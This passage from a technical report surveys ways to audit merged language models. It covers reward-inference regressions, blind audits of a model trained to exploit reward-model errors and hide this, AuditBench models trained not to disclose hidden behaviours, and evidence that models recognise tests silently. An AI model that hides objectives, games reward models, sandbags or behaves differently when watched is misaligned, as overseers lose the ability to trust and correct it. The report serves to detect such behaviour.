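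The evaluator converts the coefficients into weights on the training rewards by dividing each coefficient by its component's penalty coefficient, as with output mixing. If the coefficients are 0.3 and 0.7 and the penalties are 0.05 and 0.2, the first reward has 63% of the total weight, even though its component has the smaller coefficient (0.3). This step also assumes that each component was optimal for its reward.

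The fit works only if the components disagree often enough. If d₁ and d₂ have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of each estimated coefficient is about 5 times what it would be with no correlation, and at 0.99 it is about 50 times. Two adapters that both cause broad misalignment might be almost impossible to separate this way. The sum of their coefficients would still be reliable, and that may be all the evaluator needs for a safety question.

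Fitting the coefficients separately for code, medicine and other subjects would test whether they stay stable across subjects. Very different coefficients would suggest that no single weighted sum describes the merge, even if the fit within each subject is good.

### Reading the residual

Part of the residual may come from the disagreement bonus, −log Z, that token-by-token output mixing adds at every prefix. The evaluator can calculate this bonus from the components' probabilities and add the difference between the two responses' bonuses to the regression as another term. For a system that mixes outputs token by token, this term's coefficient should be 1 and the residual should disappear. For averaged weights, a smaller residual after adding the term would suggest that the merge behaves roughly like token-level mixing.

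The residual could come from curvature, damage, a new behaviour or a component that the developer didn't disclose. An undisclosed adapter would be easiest to detect if its preferences differed from those of the known components. If its preferences were similar, the known components' coefficients would absorb its effect and the residual would stay small.

*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) uses the most similar published method, describing each of 1,018 models by the log-probabilities it gives to the same 10,000 texts. After centring, 42 dimensions capture 90% of the variation between models, far fewer than the number of texts. The texts come from a general collection rather than being alternative responses to one prompt, so the map shows how similar models are but not what they prefer.

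The paper also proves that, for models close to the one that produced the texts, the variance of the difference between two models' log-probabilities is about twice the KL divergence between them. This variance doubles for pairs of independently sampled responses, so residuals with a standard deviation of 1.0 imply a KL divergence of roughly 0.25 between the merge and the fitted weighted product. The researchers clipped the lowest 2% of log-probabilities because a few extremely improbable texts can dominate such calculations, and the regression would need a similar safeguard.

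*Model Merging by Output-Space Projection* (Evans, Etheridge and colleagues, 2026) uses least squares for the opposite purpose, to build a merge. The method chooses how strongly to apply each part of each component's update so that the merged model's outputs match the components' outputs on sample inputs. The paper also calculates the most error in the reference model that a given set of output directions could correct. An auditor could adapt that calculation to check whether a merge's unexplained changes lie mostly in a few directions, which would suggest one specific cause, or are spread over many, like noise. Evans and colleagues found that merging a few layers could keep most of the benefit of fine-tuning, while merging every layer could add errors from interactions between layers, so merges that change every layer may leave larger residuals.

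### Asking the model to choose

The regression describes a merge in terms of its components, which may themselves be hard to interpret. Another approach starts from named values and estimates how the model trades them off. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) takes a formula that psychologists developed to explain polite speech and fits it to language models' answers.

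In a typical question, someone has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The prompt gives the expert's true opinion, from one to five stars, and the model picks one of eight remarks, such as "not amazing". The formula gives each remark a total utility:

U = ω₁ · information + ω₂ · kindness + ω₃ · impression

Information measures how well the listener could work out the true opinion. Kindness measures how favorable an opinion the listener would infer. Impression measures how well the remark projects a chosen balance φ between honesty and kindness, where φ = 1 is all honesty and φ = 0 is all kindness. This φ is unrelated to the features φ(y) above. The probability of choosing a remark is proportional to exp(αU), so α measures how consistently the choices follow the utility U.

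Murthy and colleagues fitted these numbers to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Instructions to be informative or kind shifted the numbers in the expected directions, and by more than the same instructions had shifted them in people. Letting the models reason a little raised φ by 0.23 on average. The mean squared error on answers not used for fitting was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen settings. This passes the prediction test only weakly, because random settings are easy to beat. A harder comparison would be with the model's average choices for each number of stars.

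The weights inferred from a model's choices may also be unstable across prompts. If one sentence in a prompt changes them, they describe the model together with that prompt. An evaluator should therefore test a merged model with the system prompt it will use in deployment.

The researchers also tracked eight training runs on open models and found that the choice of starting model affected the final weights more than the choice of feedback data or training algorithm. Some of a merge's trade-offs may therefore come from the reference model that all its components share. A regression on log-ratios can't detect this contribution, because log-ratios subtract out the reference model's log-probabilities.

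Murthy and colleagues didn't test merges, but questions with one-token answers are well suited to testing them, because mixing token by token is then the same as mixing whole responses. Suppose one component chooses an accurate but blunt answer over a kinder one 90% of the time, and the other does so 30% of the time. An equal mix averages their log-odds, 2.20 and −0.85, which gives 0.67, or a probability of 66%. If an equal merge of the components' weights chose the blunt answer 95% of the time, no weighted average of the two preferences could explain it, because 95% is higher than either component's rate.

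Such questions measure stated preferences, meaning what a model picks when offered a choice, and these may differ from its behaviour in open conversation. A merge can also lose the ability to answer in the required format. Choudhary and colleagues' merges, for example, stopped naming harm levels but still refused jailbreaks. In a fitted formula, that loss might look like a change in values. The evaluator should first check that the merge can answer simple factual questions in the same format, then compare its stated choices with the responses it writes in open conversation.

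### Why an inferred reward can mislead

Razin and colleagues give the strongest reason for caution about methods that use implicit rewards. They trained models to prefer four statements of agreement over four of disagreement, then tested them on paraphrases. Explicit reward models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly, while implicit rewards ranked only about 2% correctly, far worse than guessing. Raising the probability of one wording can lower the probability of another with the same meaning, because the two compete for the same places in a response.

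The gap was smaller in their tests with more realistic training data, mentioned earlier. The table gives the average accuracy over six models.

| Training data and test | Explicit reward (%) | Implicit reward (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General chat, similar responses | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat, tested on mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
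| Mathematics, different mathematics test | 98.8 | 51.5 |

This matters for the regression because every number in it is a difference between implicit rewards. A merged model could favor the same phrases as its components, and the regression would fit well even if the model no longer shared their preferences about content. One remedy is to write several paraphrases of each response, average the log-ratios over them and regress the averages. If the coefficients change a lot, the original fit mostly reflected wording. But the model really is sensitive to wording, so a reward that ignores wording will mispredict some of its choices.

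A method that uses explicit features can find only what those features represent. Suppose a model cares only about length, the features include politeness but not length, and each extra point of politeness comes with half a point of extra length. The fit will give politeness a weight of 0.5 and will predict well except on short, polite answers. Restricting the data has a similar effect, since twenty-token continuations can't reveal a preference about the endings of long answers. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that the values in their formula may not be the ones that best describe a language model.

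*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) avoids a fixed list by having a language model write the reward as a short program. The system tests each program on examples of expert and other behaviour, shows the language model where the program failed and asks for a revision. People can check the result line by line. The researchers tested the method on mazes, simulated robots and phone apps, where a program can inspect the state of the environment. A program that scores the honesty of an essay would be much harder to write.

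All these methods also assume something about how competently the model pursues its reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) instead learns how behaviour relates to reward from examples with known rewards. This worked in robot simulations even when the behaviour was far from optimal. The examples must come from the same kind of behaviour as the new case, which is hard to meet for merged models. Jointly trained models could provide examples with known rewards, but merging can cause damage that joint training doesn't. Other merged models are hard to use as examples because their rewards are also what the evaluator is trying to find.

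Finally, answers change with the wording of the prompt. Murthy and colleagues shuffled the options for every question and told each story in the first, second and third person. Rewording also makes a dataset look larger than it is. If 10 questions each appear in 10 wordings, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.8, the 100 answers carry about as much information as 12 independent ones. An evaluator should add new questions before adding more wordings, and should keep all wordings of a question together when splitting the data into fitting and test sets. Otherwise, the test partly measures how well the inferred reward predicts answers to questions that were used to fit it.

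## Can existing auditing tools find an unstated objective?

Existing auditing tools can often find a behaviour that someone deliberately trained into a model, but there is little evidence that they can find an objective nobody wrote down. Their best-known success involved an objective that the model's training data described in words. A merged model's objective has no such description, so an evaluator needs to know what each tool detects and how merging would affect that detection.

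Reward inference starts from responses or values that the evaluator has already chosen. Auditing tools are meant for an earlier stage, when the evaluator doesn't yet know what to look for.

### The 2025 blind audit

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave a model an objective and asked four teams to find it. They define a model as having an objective if its behavior is consistent with pursuing that objective in many settings, including ones absent from its training. This definition is close to the prediction and stability tests for an effective objective.

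The researchers first trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on fictional documents describing 52 errors shared by the reward models used in reinforcement learning, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the errors and for not disclosing this. Afterwards the model also exploited the other five. When a news article in the prompt described a new error, the model sometimes exploited that too, even while answering a question about a different article. The objective "do whatever reward models score highly" therefore predicted choices the model had not been trained to make.

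Each team had to explain why the model ended poems with verses about the poem itself, and list other odd behaviours with the same cause. The table shows how long each team worked before finding that the model contained information about the fictional errors.

| Team | Access | Found the objective? | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Yes | 1.5 |
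| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | No | More than 70 |

All three successful teams found the fictional documents, which made up about 450 of the 4.5 million texts in one of the datasets they received. The researcher on team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and used a sparse autoencoder to see which internal features became active. One was a feature for reward-model errors. Team 3 forced the model's replies to begin as if they were private notes, sampled hundreds of continuations and noticed mentions of reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the data for those terms when it found one of the documents by searching for a recurring fictional name.

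Team 3 had the model's weights but never used them, so the main difference between its access and team 4's was the training data. That is good evidence for the value of data, although there were only four teams, and they also differed in size and background. Team 4 noticed many odd behaviours but identified fewer than 15% of those that served the objective. It couldn't rule out that the developers had trained each behaviour separately. The training data would have helped, because it contained no examples of some of the behaviours.

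### What could replace the training data?

A merge has no training data of its own, but an evaluator can instead search the components' data in the same way, if the developers have released it. That search could reveal an objective that one component learned, but not how merging balanced several objectives, because no document describes the result.

Marks and colleagues caution that many of their techniques may work only when the key information appears explicitly in the training data. Even questioning the model may depend on this, since models may have trouble describing information that was never explicit in their training data. A merged model's objective is an extreme case of such unstated information.

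Testing the components may be more useful than examining their data, because it can address the question that team 4 couldn't answer. If one component shows an odd behaviour at about the same rate as the merge, the merge probably inherited it. If only the merge shows it, direct training is an unlikely explanation, and the evaluator should look for an interaction between components or damage from merging.

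More data can also make a search harder. In a later automated version of the same audit, agents that could search only the dataset containing the fictional documents did better than agents that could search all the training data. The agents with access to all the data looked mainly in the fine-tuning data, where they expected the problem to be. An evaluator of a model with ten components could make the same mistake with ten sets of fine-tuning data.

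### AuditBench

Because one audited model can't show how well a tool works in general, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduces 56 test models built from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers implanted the behaviours using either example conversations or documents that described them. They then trained the models not to disclose them, either on examples of discreet replies alone or with KTO, a method that also penalizes revealing replies.

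Each test model is the sum of two LoRA adapters, one that produces the behaviour and one trained on top of it to prevent disclosure. In their first account of the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that models trained on documents disclosed their behaviour in about 51% of tests without the second adapter and about 2% with one trained using KTO. A small adapter can therefore hide the behaviour another produces without removing it, and one component of a merge might do the same to another.

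AuditBench is still a limited guide to merged models. Its second adapter was trained with the first already active, and both are applied at full strength. The benchmark doesn't include adapters trained independently of each other or behaviour weakened by averaging.

The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It talks to the test model, uses any extra tool it has, and then submits ten guesses. A run succeeds if any guess matches the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool.

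| Tool available in addition to chat | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Text completion, with automatically generated prompts | 58.0 |
| Sampling user messages, with automatically generated prompts | 53.2 |
| Prefilling, with automatically generated prompts | 51.6 |
| Any of these three, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0 |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester with preset scenarios | 30.9 |
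| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3 |

In text completion, the model continues ordinary text outside the chat format. In user-message sampling, it writes the user's side of the conversation, which can reveal what kinds of conversation it trained on. In prefilling, the auditor chooses the first words of the model's reply. None of these tools requires access to the model's internals.

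The 58.0% average combines very different results for different types of model. With the best tool, the agent succeeded on 86.6% of runs against models that had learned from documents and discreet replies, and on 82.6% when the second stage of training used KTO. The average implies that it succeeded on only about 31% of runs against models that had learned from example conversations. Most merge components learn from examples or rewards, so the lower figure is probably the better guide for merged models.

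Tools that read a model's internals gave mixed results. On the easiest group of models, five such tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. On the hardest group, which combined example conversations with KTO, no tool of any kind beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

### Why useful evidence did not always help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without improving the audit, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool at all, as in two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without generated prompts.

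Other tools distracted the agent from better leads. Steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it didn't have, which the agent then investigated. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model roughly a third as often as agents without them, and half of those with summaries used their questions to follow up on Petri's suggestions.

Agents also failed to draw the right conclusion from relevant evidence. It is harder to think of a behaviour that would explain the evidence than to recognize that the evidence fits a known behaviour. For example, one test model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competition problems, but the agents asked general questions about coding and never checked for cheating.

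An evaluator of a merged model can use its components to form hypotheses, an advantage over the agent in AuditBench, which had no list of likely habits to test. If one component was trained on customer conversations and another on code, the evaluator can test for each component's known habits and see which habits the merged model shows when they conflict.

The tools that need only a model's outputs also work without a reference model, but dilution could still weaken them. If only 2% of the user messages a merged model generates resemble one component's training conversations, a batch of 20 would miss that component 67% of the time, and a batch of 100 would miss it 13% of the time. AuditBench's tool offers both batch sizes, and the larger one is safer for a merged model.

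User-message sampling, in which the model writes the user's messages, helps most with behaviours that have a narrow trigger. One test model gave only positive feedback, but only to people who worked at Anthropic. The auditing agent rarely discovered this through chat, and tools that read the model's internals didn't help. When the agent used user-message sampling, the model wrote messages from people claiming to work at Anthropic. The agent then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it.

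### Introspection adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, train an add-on that makes a model describe its own learned behaviour. The method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune many copies of one base model, each with a known behaviour. The main version of the method used nearly 600 copies.
2. Train a single LoRA adapter that works with all of them. When attached to any copy, it should make that copy describe its own behaviour in answer to a general question.
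3. Train the adapter further on pairs of descriptions, so that accurate ones become more probable than invented ones.
4. Attach the finished adapter to a new model descended from the same base and ask the same kind of question.

On AuditBench, an agent succeeded 59% of the time with this tool, 53% with the next best tool, and 44% with the best tool that reads model internals. The adapter also produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

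The lead over other tools may no longer hold, because the comparison of 59% with 53% appears to predate a correction to AuditBench. Sheshadri and colleagues found that, on average, 11.2% of the training pairs in the KTO data taught the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment. The best tool now scores 58.0%, and success with chat alone is 35.5%, down from about 37% in the first account of AuditBench. The correction probably explains most of the changes. The comparison was fair when Shenoy and colleagues made it, but comparing 59% with the newer 58.0% would mix two sets of test models.

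Over 100 questions, a copy of the reward-exploiting model disclosed 16 of the 52 behaviours with the adapter and two without it. But it never stated that it was trying to score well with reward models. An evaluator would have had a list of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and would still have had to work out what connected them. Such a list would be a useful start for a merged model, but it would not show how the model trades one habit off against another.

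The adapter's descriptions are often wrong. Shenoy and colleagues report a high rate of false positives, in which the adapter describes behaviours from its own training set. When they tested it on two models trained to underperform on purpose, it described some form of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for models that didn't underperform on purpose. If one model in ten did so, a single response describing deliberate underperformance would be correct only about 19% of the time.

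Using the tool on a merge means adding another adapter, which may interact with the merged components. Shenoy and colleagues tested it on AuditBench's two-adapter models, which are the closest to a merge of any models they tried. Their training set includes 100 models that learned a habit from just 6 to 15% of their examples, which may help the tool detect faint behaviours. But a habit that is faint because it was rare in training may differ from one that averaging has weakened.

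The method also depends on having the base model, because every training copy starts from it. Without the base, an evaluator could make the copies from the merge, but they would then start with the merge's own behaviours. Shenoy and colleagues tried the equivalent with two AuditBench behaviours. Correct descriptions fell from 22% and 26% of responses to 8% and 10%, which was still above the zero that both models scored without an adapter.

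### Activation differences

A more direct approach compares a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run both versions on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. At each of the first five tokens, they record the activations (the numbers passed between layers) halfway through the network. They then calculate:

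δ = average of (fine-tuned model's activations − reference model's activations)

The web text is unrelated to the fine-tuning, so any consistent difference, δ, is a general shift caused by fine-tuning. One way to interpret δ is to insert it into a simple prompt and see which words the model predicts. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these words included "stocks" and "investments". Another way is to add a multiple of δ to the activations while the model writes. With this addition, the same model responded to a request for a joke about a barista with advice on high-growth shares.

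Minder and colleagues gave these readings to an agent based on GPT-5 and tested it on 33 models. The agent identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models when it was also allowed five exchanges with each. An agent with 50 exchanges but no readings did so for 39%. The pass mark was low, since naming the general topic was often enough. When specific details were required, the agent with readings succeeded on 30% of the models and the agent without them on 1%.

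The method works so well partly because the test models are unusual. Every example in their training data shared a theme, and the models learned to represent that theme all the time. Mixing in unrelated web text made the traces much weaker, even at one sample for every ten training examples. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above the pass mark. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no trace. The method may therefore find little in production components trained on varied data, even before they are merged.

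Merging dilutes a trace in a different way. If fine-tuning changed the weights only slightly, the merged model's difference is approximately the weighted sum of its components' differences:

δ_M ≈ λ₁δ₁ + λ₂δ₂

Averaging shrinks each term, but this alone does little harm because Minder and colleagues adjust the scale before reading δ. The traces also blend, which is a greater problem. If two components have traces of equal length at right angles, the trace of an equal merge has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. With ten such components, the similarity falls to 0.32. If there are two traces at right angles and one is five times as long as the other, the similarity is 0.98 with the longer and 0.20 with the shorter. The evaluator might then see the dominant component's subject clearly and find no sign of the other's.

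An evaluator who has the components can avoid much of this by calculating δ for each one separately. The evaluator can then subtract the best-fitting weighted sum of these from δ_M and read the remainder in the same way. A clear theme would suggest an undisclosed component or a real interaction between components, while a meaningless remainder would suggest noise. Minder and colleagues tested individual fine-tuned models, so this use of the method still needs testing on merges with known contents.

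An exact reference model may not be essential. One experiment, covering five sets of false facts in two model families, compared fine-tuned chat models with base models from before chat training. The traces were fainter, but the agent identified the aim about as well as it did with the exact reference. An evaluator who knows only which family a merge belongs to could try the same substitution, but one who doesn't know the family has no model to compare it with.

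### Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders

An activation oracle, which answers questions about a model's activations, was one of AuditBench's two strongest tools for reading internals. On one version of the model that opposed AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs with an oracle and in 1 of 16 without.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by about 10% in either direction. The oracles also made up confident answers, such as an unrelated story about memorable brand names when one was asked about a response on electronic locks. The researchers think their simple training recipe made both problems worse, but a question always contains something an oracle can use to produce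 a plausible answer.

Their alternative, the natural language autoencoder, doesn't require the evaluator to ask a question. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short description, and another turns the description back into an activation. Reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that let the second copy rebuild the original activation accurately. The trained systems recover 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations. Training requires no labelled examples of hidden behaviours, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess the right category in advance.

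Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit of the reward-exploiting model using agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agents with an autoencoder could identify the underlying objective without seeing any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably achieved. A typical agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of the model's activations and found references to known reward-model biases. The autoencoder didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found. It mainly helped them connect those behaviours to their cause, which introspection adapters had failed to do.

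This is the most encouraging result for merges, because the audit doesn't require training data. But the model had been trained on documents that described its objective, and the autoencoder started as a copy of that model, with the same knowledge. No component of an ordinary merge has been trained on a description of the merged model's priorities. An autoencoder might show that a merge is representing a user's safety, or a test score, when it makes a choice, but it would be less likely to describe how the merge balances the two.

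The descriptions also contain many false statements. Claims about the general theme of a text are more often right than claims about names or quotations, and a claim that recurs over several tokens is more likely to be true. The descriptions also depend on the layer. In the reward-exploiting model, those from an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle mentioned reward-model biases, while those from one trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned only individual habits. Nobody knows in advance which layer suits a given merge, so failing to find an unstated objective at one layer is weak evidence that the merge has none.

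An evaluator can check a description of a model's activations by editing it and testing whether the corresponding change to the activations alters the model's behaviour. In one experiment, a system prompt offered Claude Opus 4.6 a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did mention it. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the descriptions, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. This is better evidence than the description alone, although the original behaviour was fragile and changed with small details of the prompt.

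Autoencoders don't need a reference model, because their training can start from the merge itself. But that training takes a lot of compute. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw autoencoders transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, but didn't study this carefully. If they also transfer to merges, a developer could train one autoencoder on the reference model and use it on every candidate merge. The first test would be whether the autoencoder still describes a component's behaviour as that component's mixing weight falls.

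### Where these tools stand now

In AuditBench, the tools that used only a model's outputs did best, but they may lose that advantage because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

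Models can also recognize a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used autoencoders to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized it was being tested. They found these signs in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those 10 evaluations, the model's written output never mentioned being tested. An audit based only on outputs could therefore measure how a merged model behaves in tests but miss different priorities in ordinary use.

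According to Lindsey, methods that translate activations into text already support monitors Anthropic runs in production, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. They are therefore a good source of hypotheses that an evaluator of merged models can check against the models' behaviour.

Output mixing limits these methods further, because the system has no single set of activations. An evaluator can read each component's activations, but the mixing happens outside the components. To study the resulting compromise, the evaluator has to compare the system's choices with those of its components.

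## How could an evaluator verify a claimed objective?

An evaluator can test a claimed objective by stating it precisely enough that some choices would contradict it, then checking whether the merged model makes those choices. This can't prove the claim, because other rewards could also explain the model's choices, but a claim that survives many serious attempts to refute it is safer to rely on.

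An evaluator can test a claimed objective only if it rules out some behaviour. "The model balances helpfulness and brevity" rules out almost nothing, because someone could call any preferred length balanced. A more specific claim is "One extra point of helpfulness is worth 100 extra words, whatever the subject". If one answer is one point more helpful than another but 300 words longer, and merging has shifted the model towards the longer answer, the claim is wrong for that pair. A testable claim also specifies where it applies, how large an error would count against it, and which simpler explanation it should beat, such as "the model prefers short answers".

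### The tests in order

1. Record the components, reference model, merging method and mixing weights. If the released weights don't match this recipe, the claim is about some other model.
2. Write down the predicted trade-offs before testing. This step refutes nothing, but it fixes what will count as a refutation.
3. Test new prompts on which the components' rewards conflict. Wrong predictions here refute the claimed balance. When both rewards favour the same answer, almost any weighting predicts the same choice.
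4. Remove one component at a time. This can refute a claim about which component causes a behaviour.
5. Vary the mixing weights around the deployed value. This can refute the claim that the balance follows the mixing weights, and it can reveal an abrupt change nearby.
6. Compare the merge with a jointly trained model, if that is affordable. A clear difference refutes the claim that merging was equivalent to joint training.
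7. Test the narrow harms a component may have learned as well as broad ones. This can refute the claim that merging removed them.

If the weights are open, the evaluator can check the merge recipe directly. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) samples the same positions in a merged model and its possible components, then estimates the mixing weights by least squares. For Monarch-7B, a merge of three models with published weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The tool still didn't certify Monarch-7B as a merge, because two of the task vectors had a correlation of 0.987 and the merging method had dropped changes at random, which left too much unexplained variation.

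Zhou and Rodolà set a good example by choosing, before they compared how fast broad and narrow harm faded, to report separately on mixing weights where the narrow harm kept at least half its strength. In that range, narrow harm lasted significantly longer than broad harm in 11 of 16 comparisons. They also recalculated their main result with six settings for what counted as a misaligned or coherent answer. The number of significant comparisons stayed between 19 and 22 out of 28, and none reversed.

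Ideally, the developer states the predictions and someone else writes the prompts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) recommends separating the people who test safeguards from those who build them, to reduce shared blind spots.

When removing a component, the evaluator should leave the other mixing weights unchanged. Rescaling them to sum to 1 would also change the strength of what remains. In an equal merge of two, it would double the strength of the remaining component. The joint comparison needs at least two training runs to show how much jointly trained models differ from one another.

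Testing the components can't replace the last step. Zhou and Rodolà conclude that an audit of one component describes the merge only if the rest of the mixture already shares the audited behaviour.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of prompts. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So an evaluator who sees no failures in n trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

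| Claim | Trials at one mixing weight | Trials at 21 mixing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fails less than 1% of the time | 300 | 6,300 |
| Fails less than 0.1% of the time | 3,000 | 63,000 |

Twenty-one mixing weights cover the range from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. The confidence level in the table applies to each weight separately. To be 95% confident in all 21 bounds at once, the evaluator needs about twice as many trials, or 127,000 in total at the stricter level. The evaluator could instead run 3,000 trials at the deployed weight and 300 at each of the other 20, for a total of 9,000.

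All these figures assume no failures. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so 300 trials would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1.6%. The figures also assume that the judge catches every failure. If it misses one in five, the evaluator needs 375 trials instead of 300.

The bound covers only prompts like those in the test. Three hundred answers to one question give a bound only for that question. No number of ordinary prompts can rule out a behaviour that needs a rare trigger. For each setting in their main experiments, Zhou and Rodolà collected about 1,400 coherent answers from sets of only eight questions, so their results are precise for those questions but less certain for others.

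### Calibrating the audit on known answers

An evaluator also needs to know how often the audit is wrong. To find out, researchers could plant a known objective in each of several components, merge them, and mix the resulting models with merges of ordinary components. Auditors who didn't know which was which would examine them all. The researchers would report how often the auditors recovered a planted objective and how often they reported one that wasn't there.

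No published study appears to have done this with merges of separately planted objectives. In the closest study, *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) audited 163 versions of Llama-3.1-8B with planted medical biases, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. They made some of these versions by merging a biased adapter partway back towards the base model. In one example, a mixing weight of 0.8 left the bias at full strength, but at 0.6 or below the bias was too weak to meet their standard. However, the auditing agent started with ten examples of biased answers, and no merge combined two planted objectives.

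Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, planted three objectives in each of two models, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, and included harmless controls. Their method ranked the planted objective's internal feature first in all six runs of its main test. The study is a good template for calibrating audits, but its objectives didn't compete, so it can't show whether an audit would recover the balance between competing objectives.

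Published success rates can also leave out invented objectives. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues didn't penalize wrong guesses if another guess was right. They acknowledge that the base model had quirks of its own, so a guess that misses the planted behaviour may still describe something real. A calibration study should therefore count every guess and check the unexpected ones against the reference model.

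Researchers who plant an objective in each component still don't know how a merge that averages the components' weights balances those objectives. If they mix the components' outputs instead, they can calculate the correct balance for questions with one-token answers. They could therefore use output mixes to test whether auditors estimate the balance correctly, and weight merges to test whether auditors can name the objectives.

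The planted components should come from several training methods and have a range of mixing weights. Wang and colleagues found that the way a model was trained affected how much auditing tools revealed about its bias. The study also needs plenty of ordinary merges, because even if auditors invented no objectives in 20 of them, the true rate could still be as high as 14%.

### A worked audit

Suppose a developer merges a helpfulness component with a brevity component and claims the merged model weighs the two equally. The results in this example are invented.

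The record shows that both components are LoRA adapters trained from the same reference model with a penalty coefficient of 0.5. One reward is a helpfulness score in points, and the other subtracts 1 for every 100 words. The developer averaged the adapters' weight updates with mixing weights of 0.5 each. Dividing each mixing weight by its penalty coefficient gives 1, so the claim predicts:

shift = extra points of helpfulness − extra hundreds of words

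The shift is the change in the log-odds of a longer answer over a shorter one, from the reference model to the merge. If the reference model is equally likely to give either answer, a shift of +1 means the merge gives the longer one 73 times for every 27 times it gives the shorter one.

Before testing, the developer and evaluator agree that the claim fails if the ratio of the brevity weight to the helpfulness weight is outside 0.8 to 1.25 in any subject. A separate team writes 600 pairs of answers for each of three subjects, 200 for each row of the table. In every pair, the longer answer is more helpful. The evaluator calculates the shift for each pair from the two models' probabilities and fits the weights.

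| Longer answer, compared with shorter | Predicted shift | Everyday questions | Code | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points more helpful, 100 words longer | +1.0 | +0.8 | +0.9 | −0.2 |
| 1 point more helpful, 100 words longer | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| 1 point more helpful, 200 words longer | −1.0 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −1.6 |
| Fitted weight on helpfulness | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Fitted weight on brevity | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

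If the shifts within a group have a standard deviation of 2, each average has a standard error of about 0.14. The claim holds for everyday questions and code, although the merge stays closer to the reference model than predicted. It fails for medicine, where brevity counts 2.5 times as much as helpfulness. On medical questions, merging has moved the model towards the shorter answer even when the longer one is two points more helpful and only 100 words longer.

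To find the cause, the evaluator then removes the brevity component, and the weight on helpfulness in medicine rises from 0.4 to 0.9. The helpfulness component therefore did learn a preference for helpful medical answers, and adding the brevity component suppresses most of it. The evaluator could also check this by regressing the merge's log-ratios on those of its components.

Changing the mixing weights doesn't solve the problem. With 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on brevity, brevity should count 0.67 times as much as helpfulness. The evaluator finds ratios of 0.7 for everyday questions and 1.6 for medicine, so the two rewards no longer count equally for everyday questions and still don't for medicine. Two jointly trained models give ratios of 1.0 and 1.1 in medicine. This shows that the rewards can be balanced there, so merging is the likely cause of the failure.

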